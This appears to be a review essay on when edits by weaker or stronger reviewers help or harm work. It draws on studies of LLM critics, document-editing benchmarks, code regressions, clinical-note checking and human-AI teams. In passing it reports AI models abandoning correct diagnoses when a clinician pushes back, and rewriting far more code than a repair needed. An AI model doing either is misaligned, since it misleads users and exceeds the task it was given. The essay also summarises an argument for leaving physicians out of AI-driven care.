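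These figures imply that Gemma started with about 45% of the answers right. Qwen's corrections and the errors it introduces would cancel out at a starting accuracy of 9.67/(9.67 + 9.25), or about 51%. If Qwen had the same effect on a model that started at 80%, accuracy would fall by about 5.5 points. So Gemma's small gain is not evidence that a weaker partner is safe for a strong model.

In mathematics, by contrast, the recovery rate rose by an average of 7.33 points across three pairings with a weaker peer, while the harm rate rose by only 0.76. Accuracy rose by 0.49 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. One of the three pairings used the same two models as the MuSiQue test, with a similar gap in ability (9.7 points), so the size of the gap can't explain the difference between the tasks.

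Perhaps Gemma could check a calculation more easily than a chain of facts. MuSiQue's scoring may also have exaggerated both effects. An answer had to match an accepted form exactly, so Gemma could gain or lose credit just by copying Qwen's wording. This would help explain why Qwen raised Gemma's harm rate by only 2.66 points in the first exchange when it was told to defend a wrong answer, much less than when it was trying to help. The MuSiQue test also had only 300 questions and one run, so its figures are less certain than the mathematical ones.

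The misleading peer had more influence as the number of rounds increased, so a model that rejects bad advice at first may still accept it later. After four rounds, Gemma's accuracy was 4.5 points lower than in the team of three Gemmas.

Stronger peers raised accuracy by an average of 9.58 points in six pairings, but that is mainly a reason to ask the stronger model directly. In an extended set of nine such pairings, five rounds of answers used 41 to 87 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as one call to the stronger model. The majority vote in the best round beat the stronger model's single answer in only three of the nine.

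### Training critics to help

The critics described so far had little or no training in criticism. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CTRL, a method for training a critic that guides another model's revisions. On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, the model being critiqued solved 7.88% of the problems on its first attempt. One round of criticism and revision raised this to 11.76%, and three rounds to 15.15%. The critic also helped models other than the one it was trained with.

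CTRL's advice rarely turned correct programs into wrong ones. The paper reports a regression rate of 0.85% after three rounds. Untrained critics based on Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o caused more of these errors as the rounds went on.

That low figure needs some care, because the author had few correct programs to lose. If 0.85% is a share of all problems, the author lost about 11% of the programs it first got right. It would then have fixed about 9% of the wrong ones, and at those rates the advice would break even at an initial accuracy of roughly 45%. An author that already solves most of the problems might therefore do worse with the same advice, although it might also be better at rejecting it. The experiment is good evidence that training improves a critic's advice, but the author's very low starting score makes it a poor test of the risk to strong answers.

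*Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages, one for judging whether an answer is right and one for giving feedback that improves it. In the paper's sample of 600 critiques that helped a model correct a wrong answer, 96.2% had correctly identified the original answer as wrong. The sample includes only successful critiques of wrong answers, so it can't show how often the critic would object to a right one.

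Later methods adapt the critic to the particular model that writes the drafts. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) addresses two problems with simpler rewards. A critique can be accurate but ask for a change that the writer can't make, and a better final answer doesn't prove that the critique caused the improvement. The paper's method scores the whole sequence of draft, critique and revision. It also trains the critic and the writer in turn, because a critic trained once for an older writer could become less useful as the writer's ability changes.

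In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak critic comments on a strong model's answers, and the strong model revises them. A critique enters the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a quality check. The quality check is included because a strong model may correct itself after reading a vague or irrelevant comment. This filter removes much of the bad advice before the strong model learns from it, but it requires a way to tell which answers are correct. In ordinary use, the strong model has to filter out bad advice itself.

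### When advice is safer than overwriting

An author who can refuse advice is safer only if it refuses bad advice more often than good advice. Putting the two formulas from the start of this section into the break-even formula gives

break-even accuracy = dv / (dv + fu)

For the critic that objects to 17% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, break-even would be 77% if every justified objection led to a right answer and every false alarm to a wrong one. It would still be 77% if the author acted on 85% of both kinds of objection, because repair and damage would fall by the same proportion. If the author acted on 85% of the justified objections but only 30% of the false alarms, break-even would rise to 91%.

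Some models are better than others at keeping right answers and giving up wrong ones when challenged. Under pressure from users, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. The same weak critic could therefore improve Sonnet's answers while making Haiku's worse.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested how models respond to good edits to their own drafts. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to use only capital letters or include a certain word. A program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the fault without breaking any other instruction it could check. The model that wrote the draft then decided whether to accept the edit.

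Authors refused 15.3% of these edits, compared with 20.4% for other models judging the same drafts, and the difference could be chance. In 38 of the 39 refusals, the author named a flaw in the edit instead of just preferring its own version. One edit added a required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme, which the program didn't check. Some refusals were therefore probably sensible, and the authors showed no sign of favoring their own drafts.

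But Guey and Bougault had no harmful edits to offer, because small changes of this kind almost never broke another instruction. Their experiment shows that authors can refuse advice and give reasons, but not whether they would reject a false alarm.

Another advantage of advice is that the stronger model does the rewriting. The experiment with six sizes of Qwen3 rewriter showed that a small model can damage correct parts of a draft even when the criticism it applies isn't misleading. A weak critic's comments may therefore be useful even when its rewrite would not be.

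These advantages shrink if the author isn't really free to reject advice. A prompt that demands an updated answer, a majority of critics who agree with one another, or repeated rounds of the same objection can make advice work more like overwriting. A safer arrangement would let the author return its answer unchanged and require it to check an objection before acting on it. A developer can test this by sending the author a mix of invented objections to correct answers and justified objections to wrong ones, then counting how often it changes its answer in response to each kind.

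## Editing code and structured documents

A language model often edits a text by writing all of it out again, so it can make the right change and still damage the parts that should stay the same. If a bookkeeper asks a model to correct one date in a ledger of 400 entries, a model that works this way must also copy the other 399, and a wrong digit in any of them makes a correct record wrong.

If the model miscopies each entry with probability c, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one new error among n entries is

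1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If c is 0.1% and n is 399, the chance is about 33%. An editor can do this kind of damage without disagreeing with anything the author wrote. In the science and mathematics experiments, by contrast, the editor usually did damage by replacing a correct answer with its own.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts, produced by 23 model versions, with the originals. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in overall meaning but lost some numerals and capitalised terms, and the number lost varied by model version. A missing numeral is not always an error, since a model may write "three" for "3", and the comparison doesn't estimate how often a rewrite changed the substance.

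### Edits that should cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces a much stricter test, DELEGATE-52. It has 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each contains real documents, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files the editor doesn't need.

Grading an edited document normally requires a correct version for comparison. Laban and colleagues avoided needing one by pairing each edit with its inverse, so that a perfect editor would end up with the original document. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single ledger in date order. Each step runs in a new session, so the model can't look back at the original when it rebuilds the ledger.

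A program written for each field then scores the rebuilt document from 0 to 100. For a recipe, it compares the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't affect it.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, in each environment. The table shows six of them. The last column gives the share of runs in which the first round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points.

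| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Large loss in first round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3 | 10.0 | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77.2% |
| GPT 5 Mini | 86.3 | 45.1 | 23.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% |

The three best models lost about 25 points on average over the 20 edits, and the average loss for all 19 models was about 50. These are similarity scores, so a 25-point loss doesn't mean a quarter of the words were lost.

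Weak editors were already doing much worse than strong ones after one round trip, when GPT 5 Nano had lost about 22 times as many points as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Failure to attempt the edits doesn't explain the low scores. GPT 5.4 judged a sample of steps and found that the models had at least partly carried out the instruction in 93.8% of them, and in 82.3% of those from round trips that scored below 20.

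Weak and strong editors also did different kinds of damage. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The rest came from content that was still there but wrong. A stronger editor is safer on average, but its mistakes may be harder to spot because wrong content is probably less noticeable than missing content.

For every model, round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss, and many of the others were almost perfect. The formula for independent copying errors is therefore too simple, because real errors cluster. Someone who checks two or three edits and finds nothing wrong has also learned little about the next one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one large loss in 38% of its 20-edit runs.

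### How much of the loss is copying?

DELEGATE-52 measures copying errors together with other mistakes. A model has to classify every entry to split a ledger and recalculate every amount to convert it to euros. A wrong classification or an arithmetic error would lower the score even if the model copied everything else perfectly.

A comparison by Laban and colleagues helps to separate these causes. In a smaller set of environments, GPT 5.4 scored 66.9 points after cycling through different edits, but 87.1 after repeating a single edit and its inverse ten times. The model had to rewrite the document every time in both conditions, so the losses should have been similar if careless copying were the main problem. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the particular transformations, each of which can go wrong in its own way. Edits that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting,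 merging and classifying, also tended to score lower than local changes to the text, though these correlations were weak.

GPT 5.4 also did more damage to longer documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. If it had miscopied a fixed share of entries, the two scores would have been about the same, so its error rate per entry must have risen with length. This test covered one model and five kinds of list-like document, so the size of the effect may be different elsewhere. Irrelevant files also did some harm. In the main test, removing them raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

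The losses slowed over time. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share in every round trip as in the first, it would have finished with about 56 points instead of 71.5. This is probably partly because most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so later round trips repeated earlier edits. But the damage continued, and the score was 58.7 after 100 edits.

The round-trip method can't show which of the two edits caused a loss, or whether the first edit was any good. The judge found that models had carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of steps, and a partial edit is usually easier to reverse. Laban and colleagues think this may make the scores slightly too high.

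Few people, though, would have a model take apart and reassemble a document ten times without looking at it. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a reply to the public discussion of the paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test and says commercial products can reduce the damage by checking each step. The scores are also getting old. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026, and there seem to be no published results for later models. OpenAI's best score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably do better.

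### Python and editing tools

Python programs were barely damaged. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98 on them, and Microsoft Research puts the average loss below 1%. Results in every other field were much worse. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Laban and colleagues connect this with training. Developers can check code automatically, which makes it easy to reward a model for getting code right, but there is no equally simple check for a recipe or a short story. Structure may also help, because GPT 5.2 did slightly better on repetitive documents and slightly worse on natural prose. Another possible explanation is that the scoring program for Python is more forgiving than the others. Laban and colleagues tested their scoring programs by deleting parts of documents and checking that the scores fell in proportion, but they acknowledge that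 the programs can miss some kinds of error.

Laban and colleagues found that four models did worse when given tools for reading files, writing files and running code. We might have expected the tools to prevent copying errors, because a model that can run code could change one line of a file and leave the rest alone.

| Model | Final score without tools | Final score with tools | Edits made by code alone |
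|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% |

In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the commenter simonw objected that reading a whole file and writing it back is the same process "with an extra step". The last column of the table supports this. The models wrote out files without using code in about half to four-fifths of their edits. Having tools lowered the scores of the two models that relied most on code by only about 3 points, compared with 8 or 9 for the other two. The two that relied most on code are also the two strongest models, so the pattern may have another cause.

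The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tools for small edits, which replace one passage and leave the rest of the file untouched. *PatchWrite* (2026) tested this approach on scientific manuscripts with planted faults. In a test with scripted edits, rewriting a whole section scored 0 for preserving the surrounding material, and patches limited to a few lines scored 1. Such tools would help less with much of DELEGATE-52, because a task like sorting every entry of a ledger into a new file can't leave most of the text untouched.

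### Breaking code that works

In software, a regression is a test that passed before an edit and fails after it. Even a small and sensible-looking edit can cause one. Suppose a phone's lock screen shows the n most recent messages, and the author has written this line of Python:

```python
return messages[max(0, len(messages) - n):]
```

An editor finds the line clumsy and replaces it with a common shortcut for taking the last n items of a list:

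```python
return messages[-n:]
```

The table shows what each version returns when there are three messages, A, B and C.

| n | Author's line | Editor's line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | B, C | B, C |
| 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0 | nothing | A, B, C |

Python treats −0 as 0, so when n is zero, the shorter line starts at the first message and returns all of them. A user who had set n to zero for privacy would now have every message on the lock screen. If the tests use only 2 and 5 for n, both versions pass and the regression goes unnoticed.

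*CodeChat-Eval* (Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models break working code in this way. Eight models each wrote short Python functions for 542 tasks, then revised their own code nine times, following instructions taken from real conversations between developers and models. Three of the nine instructions were cosmetic ("remove comments"), three changed the structure, and three changed the underlying logic, for example by ruling out recursion. None of them should have changed what the function does, so the original tests still applied.

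On average across the models, the share of programs that passed every test fell from 82.2% to 53.9% on one set of tasks and from 74.6% to 43.8% on the other. The next table shows the relative decline for four of the models and the average number of versions, out of ten, that passed before the first failure.

| Model | Decline on HumanEval | Decline on MBPP | Versions before first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
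| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 69.2% | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 33.8% | 42.9% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.5% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 27.1% | 6.9 |

If the decline was even across the nine revisions, GPT-5 had a net loss of around 3% of its passing programs per revision, and Llama 3.1 8B around 12%. Revisions also repaired a few failing programs by accident, but even Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B, which had the highest repair rate, fixed only 12.6% of its failing programs per revision. Each model edited its own code, so the study doesn't show what Llama would do to a program by GPT-5. It shows that a weak editor can break a lot of code even when it isn't asked to look for errors.

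Instructions to change the logic broke the most working programs, 20% on HumanEval and 23% on MBPP, with rates for individual models ranging from 7.3% to 34.0%. These averages are higher than the 12.3% of Claude's working programs that GPT-5.5 broke when reviewing them for errors, though that experiment used newer models and harder problems. Instructions to add something, such as a new code pattern, broke 16% on HumanEval and 18% on MBPP.

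The models usually made the requested change. Guo and colleagues used another model as a judge, which found the change in 73% of the failing versions and 81% of the passing ones. In one example, the model reversed the order in which a loop ran, as instructed, and the function no longer passed its tests. The judge agreed with human raters only 75% of the time, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that ignored instructions explain little of the damage.

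Some of the failures may be less serious than they sound. Guo and colleagues count a program as broken if the testing software can't extract a function with a particular name and format. They removed instructions that would obviously cause this, such as a request for a better function name, but a model could still rename a function without being asked. The models also couldn't run the tests between revisions, as many programming assistants now can.

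These results are hard to reconcile with DELEGATE-52, in which Python was the safest field. One likely reason is that the two studies measure different things. A program that is 99% the same as the original can still fail a test because of one wrong comparison, so a good score for preserving a program's text is not good evidence that the program still works. Also, most of the eight models in *CodeChat-Eval* were older and weaker than the best ones in DELEGATE-52.

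### Repairs that change too much

When the code does contain a fault, an editor may still change far more than it needs to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small faults in each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair. Half of the tasks needed a change to a single token, and none needed changes to more than two lines.

They measured excess editing as

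excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the faulty program, G is the program with the known repair, and M is the model's version. The distance d is the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. An excess of 0.2 means the model changed roughly an extra fifth of the function.

Among repairs that passed the tests, the average excess was 0.195. In one example, changing one line would have fixed an off-by-one error in a boundary, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of which checked or cleaned up the input. Other models fixed the same function by inserting as few as two lines.

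More capable models didn't reliably make fewer unnecessary edits. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, repaired 82% of the functions, but its excess editing was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, excess editing rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Reasoning before the edit helped some models and made others worse. A developer who replaces a weak editor with a strong one may get fewer wrong repairs but still get many needless changes.

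Every repair in these measurements passed its tests, but an unnecessary change can still cause problems that the tests miss. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. In 63% of them, the model had solved the task again instead of patching the fault, much like an editor that re-solves a science question. In 35%, it had changed the function's outputs or its effects on other data. Some of these changes could be harmless, but another part of a program may rely on the old behaviour, as the lock screen relied on zero meaning no messages. The functions in the study were only about 10 lines long. In a large project, more code would depend on each function, and the function's tests might not cover that code.

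When Zhu and colleagues told the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points. The instruction may have prevented needless changes that had caused some repairs to fail, or it may have hinted that the fault was small. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also included no fault-free functions, so it doesn't show whether the same instruction would stop a model from trying to repair code that already worked.

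## Doctors and models editing medical text

Google's g-AMIE study, from July 2025, is the most direct test of how experienced doctors' edits change an AI's medical notes. Vedadi and colleagues had three groups question simulated patients by text in the same 60 scenarios: g-AMIE, 20 early-career primary care physicians, and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. After each conversation, g-AMIE or the clinician wrote a note that included a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

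Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then edited the notes. They did not know who or what had written each note, and were told to edit as if they were responsible for the patient's outcome. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing.

The edits improved diagnostic quality in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, reduced it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. On average, g-AMIE's differential diagnoses became less appropriate after editing, while the clinicians' tended to improve. Edits improved 12 of the early-career physicians' 60 cases and 10 of the nurses' and assistants'.

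If edits were as likely to help as to hurt, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen about one time in 20. So the harm to g-AMIE's diagnoses is probably not just chance, but the evidence is modest.

### Why the AI's notes got worse

Vedadi and colleagues suggest the pattern could be a form of regression toward the mean. An automated rater found the correct condition at the top of g-AMIE's list in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurses and assistants. The editors therefore had less to fix in g-AMIE's notes and more correct content to damage, as they would with any author above the break-even accuracy. But ratings also vary by chance, so a note with an unusually high first rating will tend to get a lower second one even if nobody has changed it. The published results don't show how much of the fall in ratings was real damage.

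Distrust of AI is an unlikely explanation, because the editors didn't know which notes came from g-AMIE. They may sometimes have guessed, since its notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

The length of the notes may explain part of the result. Many edits to g-AMIE's notes only shortened them, for example by deleting the reasons it gave for its differential. A rater could find the remaining list less convincing even if the top diagnosis was the same. Vedadi and colleagues don't sort the 13 worse cases by type of edit, so we can't tell how many lost a correct diagnosis.

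The edits improved the notes in some ways. About 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details, a rate similar to the clinicians', and the editors consistently corrected the errors that the researchers examined. Such errors can affect the diagnosis, as when g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The editors also often added advice to seek more urgent care, whether g-AMIE or a clinician had written the note.

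In the treatment plans, the edits improved the follow-up recommendations but made the choice of tests worse. Choosing tests was one of g-AMIE's strengths, while the nurse practitioners and physician assistants had been better at planning follow-up. So the edits seem to have improved the weak parts of the draft and damaged the strong ones.

It's less clear who was right when editors and raters disagreed. The editors thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. The raters thought the editors had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. Both groups were primary care physicians with a median of 12 years' experience. The notes didn't belong to a real clinic, so some editors may have been writing for an insurer or a colleague while the raters had the patient in mind.

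The study has other limits. Actors played the patients, and the editors had no training in the workflow. They could approve a message or ask for another consultation, but they couldn't contact the patient to resolve doubts. A physician who can examine the patient may know something the AI doesn't, in which case the physician isn't necessarily the weaker editor. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. The underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is well behind the models of late 2026, which would probably leave even fewer errors for an editor to repair.

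### Models checking clinical notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models find and correct errors in medical texts written by people. It contains 3,848 short clinical texts, some adapted from medical board exams and others from the records of three US hospital systems. People with medical training planted a single error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, in about half of them. The model has to either reply that the text is correct or identify the faulty sentence and rewrite it. Of the 925 texts in the final test, 450 are correct, so a model that edits every text will do badly.

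Two doctors who completed part of the same test judged 79.6% and 71.6% of their notes correctly. The best of the 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 67.5%, although it detected far more of the planted errors than either doctor. Ben Abacha and colleagues concluded that it often flagged errors that weren't there.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the models raised false alarms, but we can calculate that rate from the accuracy and the share of errors each model noticed. The table gives the rate for two of the 2024 models and for the newer ones that Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) tested on the same notes in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*.

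| Model | Examples in the prompt | Flawed notes flagged | Correct notes flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 63% | 22% | 70.2% |
| o1-preview | None | 95% | 62% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ten at random | 67% | 24% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ten similar notes | 67% | 21% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5 | Ten at random | 96% | 55% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5 | Ten similar notes | 95% | 48% | 74.1% |

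GPT-5 detected almost every error, but it also flagged about half of the correct notes as containing errors. The doctors' rate is less certain, but if about half of the notes they read were correct, they flagged between 20% and 30% of those. The task is hard for people too. The two doctors agreed on whether a note contained an error for only 69% of the notes they both read.

The most useful change was to show the model similar cases. For each note, Ahmed and colleagues' software found the ten most similar training notes and added them to the prompt with their correct verdicts. Ahmed and colleagues think that the error-free notes among these, being similar in wording, made the models more likely to leave a correct sentence alone. Without examples, GPT-4.1 had wrongly flagged errors in 27.7% of the correct notes.

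Better prompts also help. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, had GPT-5 study its mistakes on the training notes and repeatedly rewrite the prompt. Its accuracy on the test rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, close to the better doctor's score. At that accuracy, it wrongly flagged at most 44% of the correct notes, and fewer if it missed any errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.8% with the original prompt. There seem to be no published false-alarm rates for the strongest models of late 2026.

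Ahmed and colleagues see GPT-5's high detection rate as valuable where missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable if the model only flags sentences for a doctor to check, but if the model's rewrite replaces the original, each false alarm changes a correct record.

In one MEDEC example, a note described a woman with fatigue, heartburn and pale skin, and the planted error was an order for a stool test instead of an endoscopy. GPT-4 left that order alone and changed the patient's pulse from 120 to 100. Several other models, including o1-preview, removed vitamin B12 from the supplements the patient had received. GPT-4 had no good reason to change the pulse, because a model can't work out a patient's pulse from the text the way it can judge whether a treatment suits a diagnosis.

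With similar notes in the prompt, GPT-5 picked out the faulty sentence in about 87% of the flawed notes and GPT-4.1 in about 62%. If they repaired all of those sentences and every false alarm made a correct note wrong, GPT-5's edits would do more harm than good when over 64% of the notes were correct to begin with, and GPT-4.1's when over 75% were. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported a mistake in it. If that is roughly the true error rate, about 80% of real notes are correct, and neither model should rewrite them unsupervised. GPT-5 would do more damage than GPT-4.1, even though it is more accurate on MEDEC.

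These estimates are rough. Some false alarms would only lead to harmless rewording, and patients may miss errors or report ones that aren't there. MEDEC's "correct" notes could also contain unintended mistakes. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test in English, Chinese and Arabic, and its reviewing clinicians found problems in between 5% and 12% of the items. In English these were mostly errors labelled as the wrong type, but some Arabic items described outdated procedures. A model that objects to an outdated procedure is right, even if the answer key counts the objection as a false alarm.

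### When people override better AI

Medicine is one case of a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, much as an editor would.

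To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

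In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction with 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. On the reviews, people could have scored 69% by following the AI about three-quarters of the time, without any idea of when it was right. They could not have scored 90% on the birds this way, because that is higher than either people or the AI scored alone.

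Comparing a combination with the better of two scores is biased, because the higher score is partly luck. This bias makes losses look slightly larger than they are, but it also makes gains look smaller, so it can't explain why combinations gained when people were better and lost when the AI was better.

Most of these experiments involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find papers and extract the results. Its October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 results can be compared with the AI's own score, and in those, human-AI combinations again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the data could contain errors, but the pattern matches the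 earlier analysis even though the two share almost no studies.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, so the division of work may not be the cause. But that explanation would fit the g-AMIE results, where the edits improved some parts of a plan and damaged others.

Algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow a better algorithm, probably accounts for some of the losses. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), about 75% of studies on the subject have found that people distrust or override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and the effect is strongest in highly trained experts. People can also rely on AI too much, and the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues discusses both problems. The two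 problems need different remedies, because urging doctors to trust an AI more would make them spoil fewer of its correct answers but also catch fewer of its mistakes.

### Consulting a model instead of editing it

A doctor who edits an AI's note sends out the AI's version unless they change it, whereas a doctor who consults a chatbot gives their own answer, which the chatbot can only influence.

Doctors using a chatbot may score lower than the chatbot alone without ever having damaged a correct answer. They may have asked it the wrong question, or kept their own view after reading a better one. The low score shows that they missed a chance to improve, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would spoil a finished draft.

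*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) responded to an earlier trial in which physicians who could use GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 by itself. The researchers built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case separately from the doctor, then listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Seventy physicians worked through written cases. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

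| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis second | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The physicians with AI help did clearly better than those without it, and their scores were not significantly different from the AI's own. The trial was too small to detect a gap of a few points, so the scores may not have been equal. Still, the result suggests that involving a doctor need not cause a large loss when the software makes disagreements easy to see.

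When doctors answered before seeing the AI's advice, the researchers could also see how the advice changed each answer. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so even a better adviser sometimes made answers worse.

Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* describes an experiment with a similar result on a harder measure, a test of treatment decisions. Physicians using GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. The physicians could have repaired about as many answers as they spoiled, so the nearly equal averages don't support Seampoint's conclusion that they contributed nothing.

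Doctors' opinions can also influence a model that reads them before giving its own. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but some of its second opinions partly repeated the doctor's. When it had already seen the doctor's answers, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with only 3% when it went first.

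In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 difficult published cases to 8 models in 21 configurations, along with a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. On average, the models were 5.4 points less likely to include the correct diagnosis than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

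In a separate test, the researchers examined how the models responded when a clinician disagreed with their diagnoses. GPT-4o switched to the right diagnosis every time the clinician argued for it, but it also abandoned a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning abandoned only 6% to 7% of its right diagnoses, but it accepted only about 27% of valid corrections. A doctor's objection is therefore a poor safeguard with either model.

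When the clinician's message began with an admission of uncertainty, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to bad reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than when it worked alone. The models still benefited from good reasoning. For this to work, doctors must admit doubt even when they feel sure, which may be hard in practice.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

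In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues apply this evidence to the future of medicine. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing standard treatments and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better at a task, they argue, a human who steps in to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

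Their evidence for the second claim includes the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. Medical Economics reports that they also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. They add that doctors' skills may decline as they rely on AI, which has already happened to some specialists who used it during colonoscopies. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, and perhaps much of it, by 2030.

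Two of the four authors have a financial interest in this conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which would benefit if AI took over more of doctors' work, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI. This is a reason to check how the authors chose and described the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Some of that evidence is weaker than it sounds. In one comparison, the AI was about four times as accurate as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay acknowledges that most of the studies used simulated cases and that doctors matched or beat AI in a few.

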